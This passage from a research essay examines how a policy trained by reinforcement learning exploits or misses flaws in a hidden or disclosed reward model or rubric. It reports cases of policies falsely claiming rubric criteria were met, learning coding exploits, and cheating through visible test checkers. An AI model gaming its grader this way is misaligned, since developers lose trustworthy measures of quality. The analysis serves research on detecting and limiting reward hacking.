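In the model of Ghalme and colleagues, hiding a classifier causes extra errors because people act once on a wrong estimate of it. A policy can try many times. In the earlier example, the real threshold was 2 and everyone who aimed for 1.9 failed. Suppose a policy's responses instead vary around 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 16% of them pass, and a group of eight has a 75% chance of containing at least one pass. Training makes the passing responses more likely, so the average soon rises above 2.

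This works only if the responses vary enough to reach the threshold. If they varied around 1 with the same standard deviation, practically none would pass, and a pass-or-fail grader would give the policy nothing to learn from. A graded score would still help, because a response at 1.1 would score higher than one at 1. But even a graded score can't help with a feature that never varies in the policy's responses.

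A policy therefore seems to correct its mistakes about its reward model in the directions it samples, and to leave unused any flaws it never samples. It also misses improvements it never samples. For example, a policy that never adds a useful warning can't learn from its scores that the reward model favours one. For a reward model, the equivalent of the price of opacity would then be the quality lost because the policy misses rare improvements, minus the quality saved because it misses rare exploits. Common improvements and exploits would hardly matter, because the policy finds them anyway.

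This is an inference rather than a measured result, but it makes predictions that we can compare with the evidence. One is that hiding the rule won't stop common exploits. Training on rubric scores supports this, because policies learn to game a rubric that they have never read:

- *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric, even when the explanation it was supposed to give was missing. By step 600, all eight responses got full marks in 41% of groups, so the rubric score could no longer separate good responses from bad ones there.
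- *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a strong model to check the criteria. The trained policy still won on the rubric and lost when similar judges compared whole answers without it. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalised wordiness and factual errors.
- In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical consultations raised the rubric score, but two judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. One preferred them in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

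Hiding the rule should delay rare exploits, but the evidence for this is weaker. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. The request could have made the difference by directing the model's search or by giving it permission to hack. The Qwen model in *Steering RL Training* learned much faster, even though its prompt didn't ask it to look for hacks. That may be because the same exploit worked on every problem, whereas EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models don't easily carry a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another.

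A policy that can read the scoring rule may still not exploit it. Most of the models in the earlier arithmetic-puzzle experiment didn't learn to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, although their prompts included the program that checked the answers. Seeing the rule saves a policy from having to find an exploit by chance, but the policy still has to try it.

Disclosure should also help with rare improvements, as feedback did with the missing disclaimer. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) found a similar benefit without any training. A language model played a game that it could complete only by committing to the right site with the right token, but it often stopped and announced a result instead. After the researchers added one sentence explaining how to complete the game, false verdicts fell from 18 in 59 games to none in 58, and the model tried to commit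 to a site in 42 games, up from 4. Part of the fall came from the model stopping less often, but it also gave no false verdicts in the 10 games where it did stop, compared with 18 in 43 before. At the old rate, the chance of that was about 0.4%. The experiment covered a single system and six versions of the game.

In that game, the disclosed criterion was the goal itself, so the model could satisfy it only by doing what the researchers wanted. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradicted the goal, and reading them helped models cheat. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues more generally that serious gaming is usually possible only when a rule relies on weak proxies for what the decision-maker wants to measure. If so, developers could safely disclose the parts of a scoring rule that closely match their goals. This is easier with a rubric than with a reward model, because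 nobody has a list of the features a reward model rewards.

Partial disclosure may therefore work best here too, but for a different reason than in Hikri and Rosenfeld's model, where it discourages unqualified people from trying. When Hou and colleagues varied how many missed criteria they showed the policy, five worked better than one, ten or all of them. They think a single criterion may reflect a grader's mistake, while a long list distracts from the task. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead varies which criteria count, scoring each training step on a random part of the rubric to reduce hacking. If the score is a simple weighted sum, the partial scores average out to roughly the full score, so an exploit that gets the judge to wrongly pass every criterion should still earn a high score.

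One could test the inference directly by training the same policy against the same biased judge, with and without a description of the judge's biases in the prompt. The biases that Wang and colleagues planted in their judge would suit this test. If their policy missed two of these biases only because it rarely produced the rewarded behaviour, describing those two in the prompt should lead the policy to exploit them, while describing the biases it found quickly should make little difference.
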